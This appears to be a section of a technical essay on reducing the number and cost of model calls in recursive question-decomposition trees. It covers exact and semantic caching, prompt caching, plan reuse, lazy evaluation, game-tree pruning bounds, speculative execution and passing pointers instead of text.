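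The formula assumes that hits are equally likely everywhere in the tree, which is seldom true. Small factual questions at the bottom are more likely to repeat than broad questions near the root, which tend to be unique. The store also starts empty, so early calls get fewer hits than later ones.

If the only hits in a tree with b = 5 and a depth of 4 are 312 of the 625 questions on the lowest level, the program makes 469 calls instead of 781, and the measured hit rate is 40%. If the only hits are instead two of the root's five subquestions, answered in an earlier run, the program also makes 469 calls, but the measured hit rate is only 0.4% because the questions below those two are never asked. The formula predicts 121 calls for the first case and 769 for the second. A better estimate uses a separate hit rate for each level and multiplies the resulting branching factors down the tree.

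Hit rates also differ by subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives hit rates of 55% for code generation, 45% for questions about programming interfaces and 6% for medical questions, using a cache that also accepts near matches. The traffic-weighted average over all categories is about 34%. With b = 5, that average corresponds to an effective branching factor of 3.3, while the rates for code generation and medical questions correspond to 2.25 and 4.7.

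### Trees whose questions are all different

Caching saves nothing on the first pass through a book if each subquestion contains a different chapter. A program might send the question "Does the narrator lie in this chapter?" thirty times, but each call would have a different cache key because it includes a different chapter. The same applies to Roy and colleagues' 128 pieces of a long text. Running the identical job again would require almost no new model calls, but a new question about the same book would not match any of the stored answers.

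One remedy is to have each call first write general notes on its chapter's events and characters, so that later root questions can start from the thirty stored sets of notes. If the notes leave out a detail that a later question needs, the program has to go back to the chapter.

Leaving unnecessary information out of the prompt can also help. In Yang and colleagues' satisfiability search, no two calls have the same key, because each prompt lists all the choices made so far. Suppose the only condition on Alice and Bob is that at least one of them joins the project. Three of the four possible combinations satisfy it, and all three leave the same puzzle about everyone else. If the next call received only the remaining conditions, the program could solve that puzzle once and reuse the cached answer for the other two combinations. It would need to write the conditions in a fixed order, because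 an exact match fails if anything is rearranged.

Subquestions sometimes repeat because a model redoes work it has already done. Qwen3-Coder redid its OOLONG-Pairs work five times, and if the prompts were identical, a cache could have supplied the labels for all the later batches. This would have saved money, but the labels would have been the same each time, so the repeats could not have served as a check on the first answers.

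### Prompt caching makes calls cheaper, not fewer

Model providers offer a different feature with a similar name, *prompt caching*. The provider keeps the model's internal calculations for the beginning of a prompt, and if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model skips that part of the work. OpenAI points out that the model still has to process any new input and generate a new response. So the program makes as many calls as before, and the tree has the same branching factor.

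Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for reading a stored prefix with Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $8 for ordinary input. Suppose that 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens in a 6.4-cent call are instructions shared by every call in the tree. Reading them from the cache lowers the price to 4.45 cents per call, so 781 calls cost about $35 instead of $50. Output accounts for 4 of the original 6.4 cents, so even free input would save only 37.5%.

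The discount is much larger when calls share a long document and produce short answers. With a shared document of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token question and a 200-token answer, a call costs about 81 cents without prompt caching and 2.9 cents with it. Prompt caching therefore helps when the calls in a tree contain different questions about the same document, where stored answers are no use. The document has to come before the question because the cache can't match anything after the first difference between prompts.

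Writing a prefix to Fable 5.2's cache costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. The stored prefix becomes available only once the first response has started, so a program that launches 625 calls at once should send one first, or load the prefix with a request that generates no output. By default, a prefix lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. A parent call that waits longer than that for its subcalls pays to process its own history again, unless the program has paid $16 per million tokens to keep the prefix for an hour.

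## Reusing answers when subquestions are worded differently

An exact cache misses a repeated question if a single word has changed. Chillara, Kline and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SemanticALLI*, using requests to a marketing company's dashboard builder. They filled a cache from 500 requests, and none of the next 500 exactly matched a stored one.

### Why exact matches are rare

Paraphrase is the simplest reason a cache misses a repeated question. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which have the same answer but different cache keys. Models also vary their wording at random. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look up facts themselves or delegate the lookups to subcalls. In one case, GPT-OSS searched for "Turkey real GDP growth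 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey".

Reusing answers is harder when calls add context to a question, because two calls that add different details produce different keys for the same question. When GPT-5 delegated questions about the release years of older books, it added the medium, such as "novel", to as many as 98% of them. The added details can also be wrong. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 delegated a question about a song of the same name, and the subcall correctly returned 2015. The program can safely store that answer under the question about the song, but if it stores it under the original question, it will repeat the mistake whenever a call needs the novel's release year.

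### Fixed formats and standard forms

The safest remedy is to give subquestions a fixed format. A program might accept only questions of the form `release_year(title, author, medium)`, and then code can standardize the spelling and order before the lookup. Chillara and colleagues' system similarly starts by having a model turn the user's request into a structured specification of measures, filters and charts. Later steps produce each chart, and their cache keys come from the specification, not from the user's words. The 500 requests led to 4,841 of these steps, and 4,023 (83.1%) matched a stored one exactly.

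Each request therefore caused 9.7 later steps on average but only 1.6 new calls. If steps repeated this often at every level of a call tree, a tree of depth 4 would need 17 calls instead of about 9,800. That much repetition is unlikely at every level, because charts are the most standardized part of the work and the step that interpreted the request had no exact matches.

If subquestions arrive as free text, a cheap model can rewrite them in a standard form before the lookup. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) tests this on database queries, about a third of them in ordinary language and the rest in SQL, a database language. Matching the literal text gave an average hit rate of 28.2%, while matching a model's summary of each query's meaning gave 82.0%. The system can also derive some answers from stored ones, such as by adding monthly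 totals to get a yearly total. On suitable workloads, this raised the hit rate from 37% to 80%. Database queries suit this method because most reduce to a measure, a grouping and some filters, whereas a question about a narrator's motives has no such form.

Rewriting each subquestion adds a model call to every cache lookup, including the ones that miss. For the same number of tokens, a Claude Haiku 5.5 call costs one eightieth as much as a Claude Fable 5.2 call, so rewriting with Haiku pays for itself if it produces one extra hit in 80 subquestions. Fewer extra hits are needed if each one saves a whole subtree of calls.

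### Matching by similarity of meaning

A *semantic cache* reuses the answer to a stored question if that question is close enough in meaning to the new one. It compares questions by their *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers (3,072 in Chillara and colleagues' system) that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cache finds the stored question whose embedding is closest to the new question's and computes their similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity reaches a chosen threshold, the cache returns the stored answer; otherwise the program makes a new call.

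With a threshold of 0.90, Chillara and colleagues found matches for 194 of 500 requests. They measured reuse but not accuracy, so it is unclear how many of those matches were right.

Raising the similarity threshold makes the cache less likely to return an answer to a different question, but also makes it miss more true paraphrases. "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a similarity of about 0.96, but they need different answers because the two figures credit sales to advertising by different rules. A threshold of 0.97 would separate them but also reject many harmless rewordings. Chillara and colleagues instead require the key terms to match exactly and let the rest of the wording vary. Requiring exact matches also makes sense for names, dates and numbers in any subquestion.

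Call trees are difficult for this method because neighboring subquestions often differ in just one detail. *ITER* (2026) analyzes 26,482 runs of a search agent and reports an average similarity of 0.657 between consecutive queries in a run, compared with 0.237 between queries from different runs. A cache filled by one tree probably contains more near misses than a cache of unrelated requests.

### What an error limit costs in hits

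Schroeder and colleagues found that right and wrong matches have heavily overlapping similarities, so no single threshold separates them well. Their cache, vCache, learns a separate threshold for each stored question. Whenever it makes a new call, it checks whether the new answer agrees with the one it could have reused. From these records it estimates p, the probability that the stored answer is right at a given similarity. The user sets a maximum error rate δ, and the cache then makes a new call with a probability of at least

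(1 − δ − p) / (1 − p)

If δ is 1% and p is 95%, the method makes a new call 80% of the time. It counts those calls as right, and the 20% of answers it reuses are right 95% of the time, so 99% of all answers count as right. If p is 99% or higher, the cache can always reuse the answer. In practice, the method uses a pessimistic estimate of p because it has few records for each question.

In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, vCache had up to 12.5 times as many hits as caches with a fixed threshold, and up to 26 times fewer errors. But its hit rates are low when the error limit is strict. The first three columns below show figures for vCache on chat prompts from *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026). The other columns apply these figures to a call tree with b = 5 and depth 4, which has 781 calls without a cache.

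| Error limit | Hit rate | Wrong answers per 100 requests | Calls in the tree | Expected wrong answers from the cache | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 0.27 | 687 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 0.57 | 603 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 2% | 13.6% | 1.29 | 452 | 6.7 | 0.1% |

With a limit of 1%, the cache saves less than a quarter of the calls and introduces almost four wrong answers. A chat service might accept that because each error affects only one reply, but in a tree of recursive calls, one wrong subanswer can make the root answer wrong.

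The hit rate also depends heavily on the workload. At the same 1% limit, vCache answered 14.4% of classification prompts but only 0.4% of questions from Quora. Surplus, another method in the comparison, answered about 12% of search queries, against vCache's 5%.

A single tree may be too small for vCache to learn from. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports hit rates of at most a few percent with its own version of the method. Before the cache can reuse an answer, four later requests must have that question as their closest match, and all four still go to the model, so the earliest possible hit is the sixth time a question comes up. vCache's guarantee also assumes that requests are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, but subquestions depend on their parents and change from level to level.

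### Reusing a plan instead of an answer

Two questions with different answers may still need the same steps. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, give the example of Costco's working capital ratio for 2019 (1.01) and Best Buy's for 2021 (1.19). A semantic cache that matched the two questions would return the wrong number, but the same plan of finding current assets and current liabilities, then dividing the first by the second, works for both.

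Their system stores plans with the company names and figures removed. For each new task, a small model extracts a keyword such as "working capital ratio". If the cache has a plan under that keyword, a cheap model adapts it to the task; if not, an expensive model makes a new plan. Across their benchmarks, this halved costs on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, they also tried accepting similar keywords:

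| Matching rule | Hit rate | Cost of the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 0% | $4.03 | 91.0% |
| Same keyword | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keyword similarity above 0.8 | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Keyword similarity above 0.6 | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Extracting the keywords cost only half a cent of the $1.86. Even with exact keyword matching, the savings came with a 5.5-point drop in accuracy on this benchmark.

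In a call tree, reusing a stored plan saves the work of deciding how to split a question, but the subcalls still have to run and the branching factor stays the same. With b = 5 and a depth of 4, only 156 of the 781 calls split a question, so plan reuse can reduce the work in at most a fifth of the calls.

### How often subquestions repeat

The hit rates in these studies come from user requests and benchmark tasks, not from decomposition trees. Users of the same service tend to ask about the same things, but subquestions in different branches of a tree may not overlap in this way. No published study appears to measure how often subquestions in a tree repeat in different words.

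The closest figures come from search agents. Stojanovska and colleagues compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches for the same item and found that 9% were the same search reworded. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), based on more than 14 million search requests, finds that near-duplicates made up about a third of the moves in sessions it calls declarative. Many of these are retries after a search that didn't help. A cache would avoid running the search again, but it would return the same unhelpful results.

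Potamitis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Cache Saver* that about 50% to 65% of prompts were exact duplicates when models searched for solutions step by step. In such a search, the program often repeats a prompt on purpose to get a different suggestion, so their cache never reuses an answer within the same search. Its average saving was 21% when they ran a single method on its own.

Developers can measure repetition in their own programs fairly easily. They can run a few trees without a cache, log every subquestion, have a model group those that should have the same answer, and check some of the groups by hand. If 780 subquestions fall into 600 groups, a cache with perfect matching can answer at most 180 of them, a hit rate of 23%.

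### When a visible budget prevents matches

Patchwork's developers noted that even identically worded questions can fail to match in the cache if their prompts show different remaining budgets. With budgets from 1 to 999, one question could have 999 different cache keys. Refunds make matches even less likely, because the remaining budget then depends on how much earlier subquestions used. Ought expected substantially fewer cache hits as a result.

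Rounding to the nearest power of 10, as Ought suggests, would reduce the 999 versions to four: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. But a call with 600 units left would be shown 1,000 and may plan more work than its limit allows, so the program still has to enforce the real limit. Rounding down to a power of 2 gives ten versions and never overstates what is left, and the figure shown is always more than half of the true one.

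Ought also suggested hiding the budget behind a pointer, so that a person would have to ask for it, for example to the nearest power of 10. Calls in which the person never asked could then share answers even if their budgets differed. A third proposal was to predict what the person would do instead of requiring an exact match, so that similar situations could count as the same. This would bring back the risk of false matches, such as reusing a plan for 1,000 calls when only 10 are left.

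### How a wrong stored answer spreads

Even when every match is correct, caching changes how errors are distributed. Suppose ten calls in a tree need the same subanswer, and a model gets it wrong 1% of the time. If each call computes it separately, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer, but almost no chance that all ten do. With a cache, there is a 1% chance that all ten get a wrong answer, and otherwise none does. Caching therefore helps when every piece of a task has to be right, but hurts when the program compares branches to catch mistakes, because branches that share a wrong answer will agree. If the cache persists between runs, the mistake also affects later root questions.

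Semantic matching creates another problem for voting. An exact cache can keep votes separate by including the vote's number in the key, but changing one digit barely affects an embedding, so the number has to be a separate field that is matched exactly. Each vote's subquestions also need to carry that number. Otherwise, three votes that split a question differently could still receive the same stored subanswers, and the program would run separate subtrees without getting independent results.

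Dai and colleagues let the programmer mark each use of a model as *repeatable*, which replays stored answers, or *independent*, which always takes unused ones. They tested this on a program that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming problems. Scores for the same description should be repeatable, while each new repair attempt has to be independent. Increasing the number of sample programs from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 with the stored samples and $1.68 without them. By the same logic, a call tree that goes from three votes to five should only need to generate the two new ones, if it kept the first three as separate answers.

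### Checking, tracing and expiring answers

A cache can meet its error limit and still return mostly wrong answers, because the limit applies to disagreement with the model, not to whether the answers are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modeled on vCache and found that 62% to 92% of its hits were wrong. The model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time. The paper's own method, which reuses derivations that have passed a check, was 25% to 65% accurate.

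A program can also check whether two questions match. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache in which a second model, the judge, reviews possible matches in the background and approves them for later use. If the judge wrongly approves a share ε of the pairs it reviews, and a share p of requests use approved matches, the added error rate is at most ε × p. With ε = 2% and p = 10%, that is 0.2% of requests, or about 1.6 wrong answers among 780 subquestions. The judge works in the background so that users don't have to wait for it. Waiting is easier to justify in a call tree, where a check costs $0.0008 at Haiku's price and may prevent a false match or save a subtree of 156 calls costing $10.

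Some errors will get past any check, so the program should store each answer with a record of the model, source material and subanswers behind it. It can then find everything that relied on a mistake. Ought proposed a similar way to update workspaces that stay open. When someone changes an answer, the program marks the workspace above it as stale, and the change moves up the tree from there. In a tree with b = 5 and depth 4, suppose ten calls used the same wrong answer from the lowest level. At most 26 calls, including those ten, need rechecking, provided the correction doesn't lead to new subquestions.

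Giving cached answers an expiry time limits the damage from unnoticed errors. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a semantic cache that deletes answers after five minutes. That suits search results, but a tree of 781 calls that run one after another takes more than four hours, so most answers would expire before another branch could use them. Setting the limit by type of question makes more sense, because some answers, such as the product of 3 and 5000, never go out of date.

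### Lemmas and other answers that a program can check

Mathematical proof avoids most of these problems. Vaniver remarked that HCH might prove the same lemma thousands of times. A cache is ideal for this if the lemmas are written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Once a lemma passes, it is correct no matter which model proved it, and its cache entry never needs to expire.

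False matches are also much less harmful in theorem proving, because the proof assistant rejects any step where a lemma doesn't fit, and the prover loses only the time spent on the attempt. A prover can therefore search its stored lemmas with a low similarity threshold and try the closest ones on its current goal. The remaining risk is in translating a question from ordinary language, because the formal statement that gets proved may not mean the same thing as the question.

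Weaker checks can still allow partial reuse. *StepCache* (2026) describes a cache that stores the individual steps of an answer and tests them before reuse, with simple checks for mathematics and structured data. In its evaluation, the system reused stored steps unchanged for 79.7% of requests, while 5.4% needed some steps regenerated and 14.9% needed an entirely new answer.

*Many Steps into One* also tests a cache that stores only verified answers and requires an exact match. The cache returned almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13% of queries in a single step, because verifying answers does not make questions repeat more often.

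## Running only the subquestions the answer needs

*Lazy evaluation* runs a subquestion only when something needs its answer, so it can save calls even when no subquestion repeats and a cache would not help. Suppose a museum wants to know whether it can lend a painting to a gallery abroad. One subquestion is whether the donor's contract allows foreign loans, and four others cover the painting's condition, insurance, transport and the gallery's security. If the contract forbids foreign loans, the program doesn't need the other four answers. In a full tree with b = 5 and a depth of 4, a program that starts all five subquestions at once makes 781 calls. A lazy program that checks the contract first makes 157 if the loan is forbidden, one for the root and 156 for the contract subquestion.

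Ought adds that a subtask only has to produce as much detail as the reader of its answer needs. If the contract does allow the loan, one serious crack in the paint is enough to rule the loan out, so a full condition report is unnecessary.

The order of the questions matters. Suppose that subquestion A costs c_A calls and has a probability p_A of settling the matter with a "no", and that B has c_B and p_B, independently. Asking A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B on average, and asking B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A. A should therefore go first if

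c_A / p_A < c_B / p_B

If checking the contract takes one call and rules out the loan 20% of the time, while checking the painting's condition takes 156 calls and rules out the loan 50% of the time, then checking the contract first takes 125.8 calls on average, compared with 156.5 for checking the condition first.

### How Patchwork delays the wait

Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork for Ought in 2018. When a person asks a subquestion in it, the program immediately returns a reference to the future answer. The reference starts out locked, which means that the person can't see what is behind it but can include it in other questions. A person could type:

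```
ask Who wrote this novel?            (answer will be at $a1)
ask Where was $a1 born?              (answer will be at $a2)
ask What language do they speak in $a2?   (answer will be at $a3)
unlock $a3
```

The first three lines cause no waiting. On the fourth, the program pauses this person's work until the third answer is ready, then shows a new version of the workspace with the answer visible. The person at the top never has to see the author's name or birthplace. Whoever answers the second question will probably have to unlock `$a1`, and only that person waits for it.

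Ought's description specifies when a person waits, but not whether a subquestion that nobody unlocks still goes to someone to answer. If it does, the method saves only time, not calls. In *Concurrency without Model Changes*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give language models a similar reference, called a future, but start the work behind it immediately. A model can write its next request while the first is running, but the number of calls stays the same. The programming language described in *PPDL* (2026) also runs independent model calls in parallel and waits only for the answers that an expression depends on.

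To save calls, a program has to store the question and start it only when a call opens the reference:

```
ask(question):      store the question, return a reference, start nothing
open(reference):    if the question has no answer yet, run it now
                    return the answer
```

Opening a subquestion usually takes the model another turn, and each turn rereads the history. With 3,000 tokens of history, the rereading costs 2.4 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 before the model writes anything. That is little to pay for a chance to skip a 156-call subtree costing about $10, but it uses up more than a third of the saving from skipping a single 6.4-cent call. Near the bottom of the tree, asking several small questions together can be cheaper.

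### The best case, from game trees

Research on two-player games shows how much skipping can save at best. Suppose a buyer has ten suppliers with ten ratings each, and wants the supplier whose lowest rating is highest. The buyer checks all of supplier A's ratings, and the lowest is 6. If B's first rating is 4, B can't beat A, so the buyer can skip B's other nine ratings without changing the result. In the best case, the buyer checks ten ratings for A and one for each of the others, or 19 instead of 100.

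*Alpha-beta pruning* does this at every level of a game tree, where one player picks the move with the best outcome and the opponent picks the reply with the worst. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that, with ideal move order, it examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of the b^d positions on the lowest level, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. To show that the first player can get at least a certain score, a program needs only one move at each of that player's turns, but every reply. To show that the player can't get more, it needs every move but only one reply to each. The two sets share one position. For b = 10 and d = 6, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1 = 1,999 positions instead of 1,000,000.

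Questions above the lowest level of a call tree also require calls, so the next table applies the formula to every level and adds up the results for b = 5, at 6.4 cents a call.

| Depth | All calls | Calls with ideal order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 ($2) | 15 ($1) |
| 4 | 781 ($50) | 93 ($6) |
| 6 | 19,531 ($1,250) | 491 ($31) |
| 8 | 488,281 ($31,250) | 2,489 ($159) |

The number of calls still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 5 for every two levels instead of 25, so the effective branching factor is roughly the square root of b. With a budget of 1,000 calls, ideal skipping raises the maximum depth from 4 to 6.

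Getting close to this ideal takes good guesses about which question to ask first. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) reports that an alpha-beta search ranges in size from about b^(d/2) to b^d, depending on the order in which it tries moves. The paper examines strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello at positions where one good enough move made the rest irrelevant. At positions the programs searched deeply, the first move tried was good enough more than 90–95% of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where most positions are, the figure fell to roughly 90%, and to 75% for the Othello program.

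The game programs got many of their first guesses from shallower searches of the same position. A recursive model could likewise run with a low depth limit first, then use the results to order the subquestions in a deeper run. With b = 5, a full run at depth 1 adds only six calls. But developers tuned the game programs' scoring rules for years, and a model may be much worse at guessing which subquestion will settle a new problem.

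A subcall's question also has to specify what would make further work pointless. "Is any of B's ratings below 6?" lets the subcall stop at the first rating below 6, whereas "What is B's lowest rating?" requires it to read all ten. The answer to the narrower question is harder to reuse, because a later call can't use a stored "yes" to determine whether any rating is below 3. But skipping and caching can work together. In Plaat and colleagues' tests, reusing results for repeated positions shrank the ideal chess tree by a further factor of four at depth 9, on top of the savings from skipping.

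### Yes-or-no questions in random order

Suppose that in a tree of yes-or-no questions, every question above the lowest level has two subquestions, and the levels alternate between "and" (yes only if both answers are yes) and "or" (yes if either is). For any fixed order of asking, some set of answers forces the program to ask all n questions on the lowest level. If the program instead picks at random which subquestion to ask first, the expected number of lowest-level questions it asks is at most about n^0.753, whatever the answers are. This bound doesn't depend on good guesses.

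The exponent comes from two kinds of question. Some need both subanswers, such as an "and" whose answer is yes. Let F(i) be the expected number of lowest-level questions for one of these with i levels below it. For others, such as an "and" whose answer is no, a single subanswer can be enough. Let G(i) be the expected number for one of these in the worst case, where only one of the two subanswers is decisive and the program asks the other one first half the time. Then

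F(i) = 2 × G(i−1)

G(i) = F(i−1) + ½ × G(i−1)

with F(0) = G(0) = 1. Both grow by a factor of (1 + √33)/4, or about 1.69, per level instead of 2. Since n = 2^d, this gives n^0.753. Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, in *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority*, credit this upper bound to Snir. Saks and Wigderson (1986), in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees*, proved that no other randomized method can do better by more than a constant factor.

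| Order of asking, 20 levels | Lowest-level questions | Growth in n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, worst case | 1,048,576 | n |
| Random order, worst case | 32,000 to 38,000 | about n^0.753 |
| Decisive subquestion always first | 1,024 | n^0.5 |

Random order avoids about 97% of the questions at this size, but the number asked still grows exponentially with depth. The saving is much smaller in shallow trees. At depth 4, random order needs an average of up to 8.75 of the 16 lowest-level questions.

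### Skipping the third vote

The same reasoning reduces the number of calls needed for voting. If a program takes three votes and the first two agree, the third can't change the result. Magniez and colleagues study trees in which every answer is the majority of three subanswers. Asking two at random, and the third only if they disagree, reduces the worst-case growth factor from 3 to 8/3 per level. Their best method lowers this to about 2.65, and they prove that no method can get below 2.5.

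Model calls can do better than this worst case because their votes usually agree. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time, the first two votes disagree, and a third is needed, about 2% of the time, so a question takes 2.02 votes on average. For the tree with three votes per question and shared subanswers, this reduces the total from 2,343 calls to about 1,580, with the same 79% chance of a right final answer. If each vote asks its own subquestions, the saving multiplies at each level, and the total falls from 162,723 calls to about 23,500.

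### Questions that need every part

Skipping saves nothing if every part can change the answer. Counting exactly how many entries in a list are about places requires a label for each entry, and a sum requires every term. The multiplication tree in the first section has no calls to skip. OOLONG's tasks are mostly of this kind. Some questions are in between. In the Go experiment, only proving a loss required checking every legal move.

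The program can sometimes run fewer subquestions if the root needs less than an exact count. Suppose a list has 3,182 questions of two kinds, and the root only needs to know which kind is more common. If one kind makes up 70% throughout the list, then after 2,273 questions its lead exceeds the number left, and the program can skip the other 909. If a tiny risk of error is acceptable, a random sample of 200 questions is almost certain to give the right answer.

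### When to stop asking

A model can always think of another subquestion for an open-ended question, such as why a company failed. A sensible rule is to ask another only if its answer could change the parent question's answer. The program can have the model first write down which possible answer would change its conclusion, and skip the subquestion if the model can't name one. This check adds perhaps 30 tokens of output, or about a tenth of a cent on Fable 5.2.

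A program has to apply the rule to the remaining subquestions together. If the first two of five votes agree, no single remaining vote can change the leader, but the other three together can, so a program that tests each vote separately would stop too soon.

A subquestion may not be worth its price even if its answer could change the result. Ought considered basing Patchwork's budgets on the *value of information*, which is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision. Suppose a right root answer is worth $20 more than a wrong one, and another subquestion has a 10% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one. The subquestion is then worth $2, which justifies a 6.4-cent call but not a $10 subtree. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and a model that is too confident in its first answer will underestimate them.

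A rule that stops calls too early produces short runs that look efficient but give confident wrong answers. To check for this, a developer can pick 100 stopped calls, run a few more subquestions for each, and count how many answers change. If none do, the true rate of change is probably below 3%. If 20 change and most of the new answers are better, the rule stops calls too early.

A model that keeps rechecking makes many more subcalls after its answer has settled, as DeepSeek did in its 741.5-second run on OOLONG. This is easier to spot if the program records the call's draft answer after each subanswer. The program can then warn the model, or end the call, after a set number of subanswers leave the draft unchanged. If that number is too low, the call may end before a useful change, so the developer should base it on how late useful changes happen in test runs.

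### Skipping steps in a fixed plan

Stopping when the answer is ready still wastes work if irrelevant steps run first. *LazyAgent* (Heng, 2026) describes a scheduler from the company Tote AI that avoids this. The scheduler works backward through the plan from the requested output, marks every step the output depends on, and runs only those. Marking the steps takes no model calls. Asking a model whether each step is needed would add work for every step in the plan, including the ones that run, and could cancel out the saving.

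In one example, a recorded astronomy workflow of 58 jobs produces three single-band images and a color mosaic, and the user wants only one of the single-band images. A scheduler that stopped when that image was ready ran 56 jobs, because the jobs that needed the most computation had no prerequisites and started first. LazyAgent ran 19 and used 74.8% less processor time.

Heng also tested the method live on an application with 11 model calls that produces seven documents about a software release. Across 40 requests for one or more of the documents, the method cost 24.0% less and used 20.7% fewer tokens than the version that stopped when the requested documents were ready. Total running time fell by 12.5%, but the requested documents did not arrive measurably sooner. Quality scores matched on 39 of the 40 requests. On requests for all seven documents, token use was about the same.

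This kind of scheduler probably saves little in a tree a model builds for a single question, because few of the tree's steps are irrelevant from the start. In 28 plans written for individual data-science tasks, 137 of the 139 steps served something the task asked for. When any one of several alternatives would satisfy a request, each may be needed until one succeeds, so LazyAgent does no better than stopping at the first success. The scheduler is more useful for a stored plan that serves many different questions.

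The plan also has to list its dependencies correctly. When Heng removed one dependency at random from workflow plans, 34.0% of requests failed with LazyAgent and 15.9% failed with the other scheduler, which sometimes ran the required step anyway. Adding the missing dependency and retrying fixed all the failures, but this works only when a step can detect that its input is missing.

### Paying for speed with wasted calls

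Waiting to see whether a subquestion matters turns parallel work into sequential work. With b = 5, a depth of 4 and 20 seconds per call, the full tree of 781 calls takes 100 seconds in parallel and costs $50. The ideal lazy tree has 93 calls and costs $6, but it takes 31 minutes if the calls run one after another. When a question needs all its subanswers, its subquestions can still run in parallel.

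*Speculative execution* is a compromise in which the program starts a subquestion before it knows whether it will need the answer, or what the exact question will be. Patchwork's developers suggested predicting what is behind a locked reference, continuing from the prediction and redoing the work if it was wrong. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a formula for deciding when an early start is worthwhile. If P is the probability that the early work turns out to be useful, L is the time it would save in seconds, λ is the value of a second and C is the cost of the work, the expected gain is

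P × L × λ − (1 − P) × C

Work done early counts as extra only when its result goes unused, because the program would otherwise have had to do it later. Fareed also lets the user require a larger gain before the program risks doing unneeded work.

Suppose time is worth $100 an hour, or 2.78 cents a second, and a subquestion has a 70% chance of being needed. Starting a single call early could save 20 seconds, for an expected gain of 37 cents. Starting a subtree of 156 calls early could save 80 seconds if its calls run in parallel, but the expected loss is $1.44. The subtree breaks even only if the chance that it is needed is at least 82%. If every call uses Claude Haiku 5.5, the subtree costs about 12 cents and breaks even at 5%, so starting work early makes much more sense with cheap models.

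The deeper a subquestion is, the less likely it is to be needed. If each subquestion has a 70% chance of being necessary once its parent is, a program that starts three levels early will need the lowest one only 34% of the time. Fareed restricts the method to calls whose effects the program can discard, repeat safely or hold back, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Fareed tested the formula only on synthetic data.

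Measured speedups from guessing the next step are small so far. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports a live test on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. A cheap model predicted the main model's next action so that the program could start it early. The predictions were right for 40.0% of 610 steps but saved only 892 of 19,024 seconds, a speedup of 1.05 times. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) notes that extra requests can also slow down the model server when many users share it.

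Starting work the model has already requested gives larger gains, because none of it depends on a guess. Feng and colleagues made a coding agent 1.40 times as fast on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, and the share it solved went from 79.0% to 79.3%. On HotpotQA, where the model delegated subquestions to other calls, their method was 1.24 times as fast with the same accuracy. Each HotpotQA test combined two unrelated questions, which gave the method more independent work to run in parallel than a single question would.

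A program can run the necessary subquestions first and use any capacity that would otherwise sit idle for those likely to be needed. Heng simulated this with four workers on the recorded workflows. Results arrived 33.4% sooner than with the scheduler that stopped on success, compared with 34.2% sooner when only the necessary steps ran. The extra steps still cost money, so running them is worthwhile mainly when later requests are likely to use their results.

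## Passing pointers instead of text

Even a call tree with no repeated or unnecessary questions can waste money by copying text from call to call. On Claude Fable 5.2, writing a 10,000-token passage into a subquestion costs 40 cents, and reading it in the subcall costs another 8 cents. Copying the passage down four levels this way costs $1.92. Passing a *pointer*, a short reference to the passage, costs a fraction of a cent, and only the calls that open it add the cost of reading the text.

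Some data is too large to copy at all. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which wouldn't fit into the message to the first person. With pointers, the list can be a chain of pairs, each with one item and a pointer to the rest. Programmers call this a linked list. Suppose the question is whether any of a million customer letters mentions a refund. The first call could go like this:

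```
question:   Does any letter in $1 mention a refund?
open $1:    [$1: first letter $2, other letters $3]
open $2:    [$2: Dear Sir, my kettle arrived on Tuesday ...]
ask:        Does any letter in $3 mention a refund?
```

The call reads one letter, however long the list is. If that letter mentions a refund, the call returns yes. Otherwise, it makes a subcall about the rest of the list and returns the result.

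Pointers don't reduce the amount of reading. The layout of the data determines how deep the calls go. The linked list can produce a chain of a million calls, far beyond any usual depth limit. If each pointer instead leads to 100 smaller groups, the depth is 3 and the tree has 1,010,101 calls, nearly all of which read one letter each.

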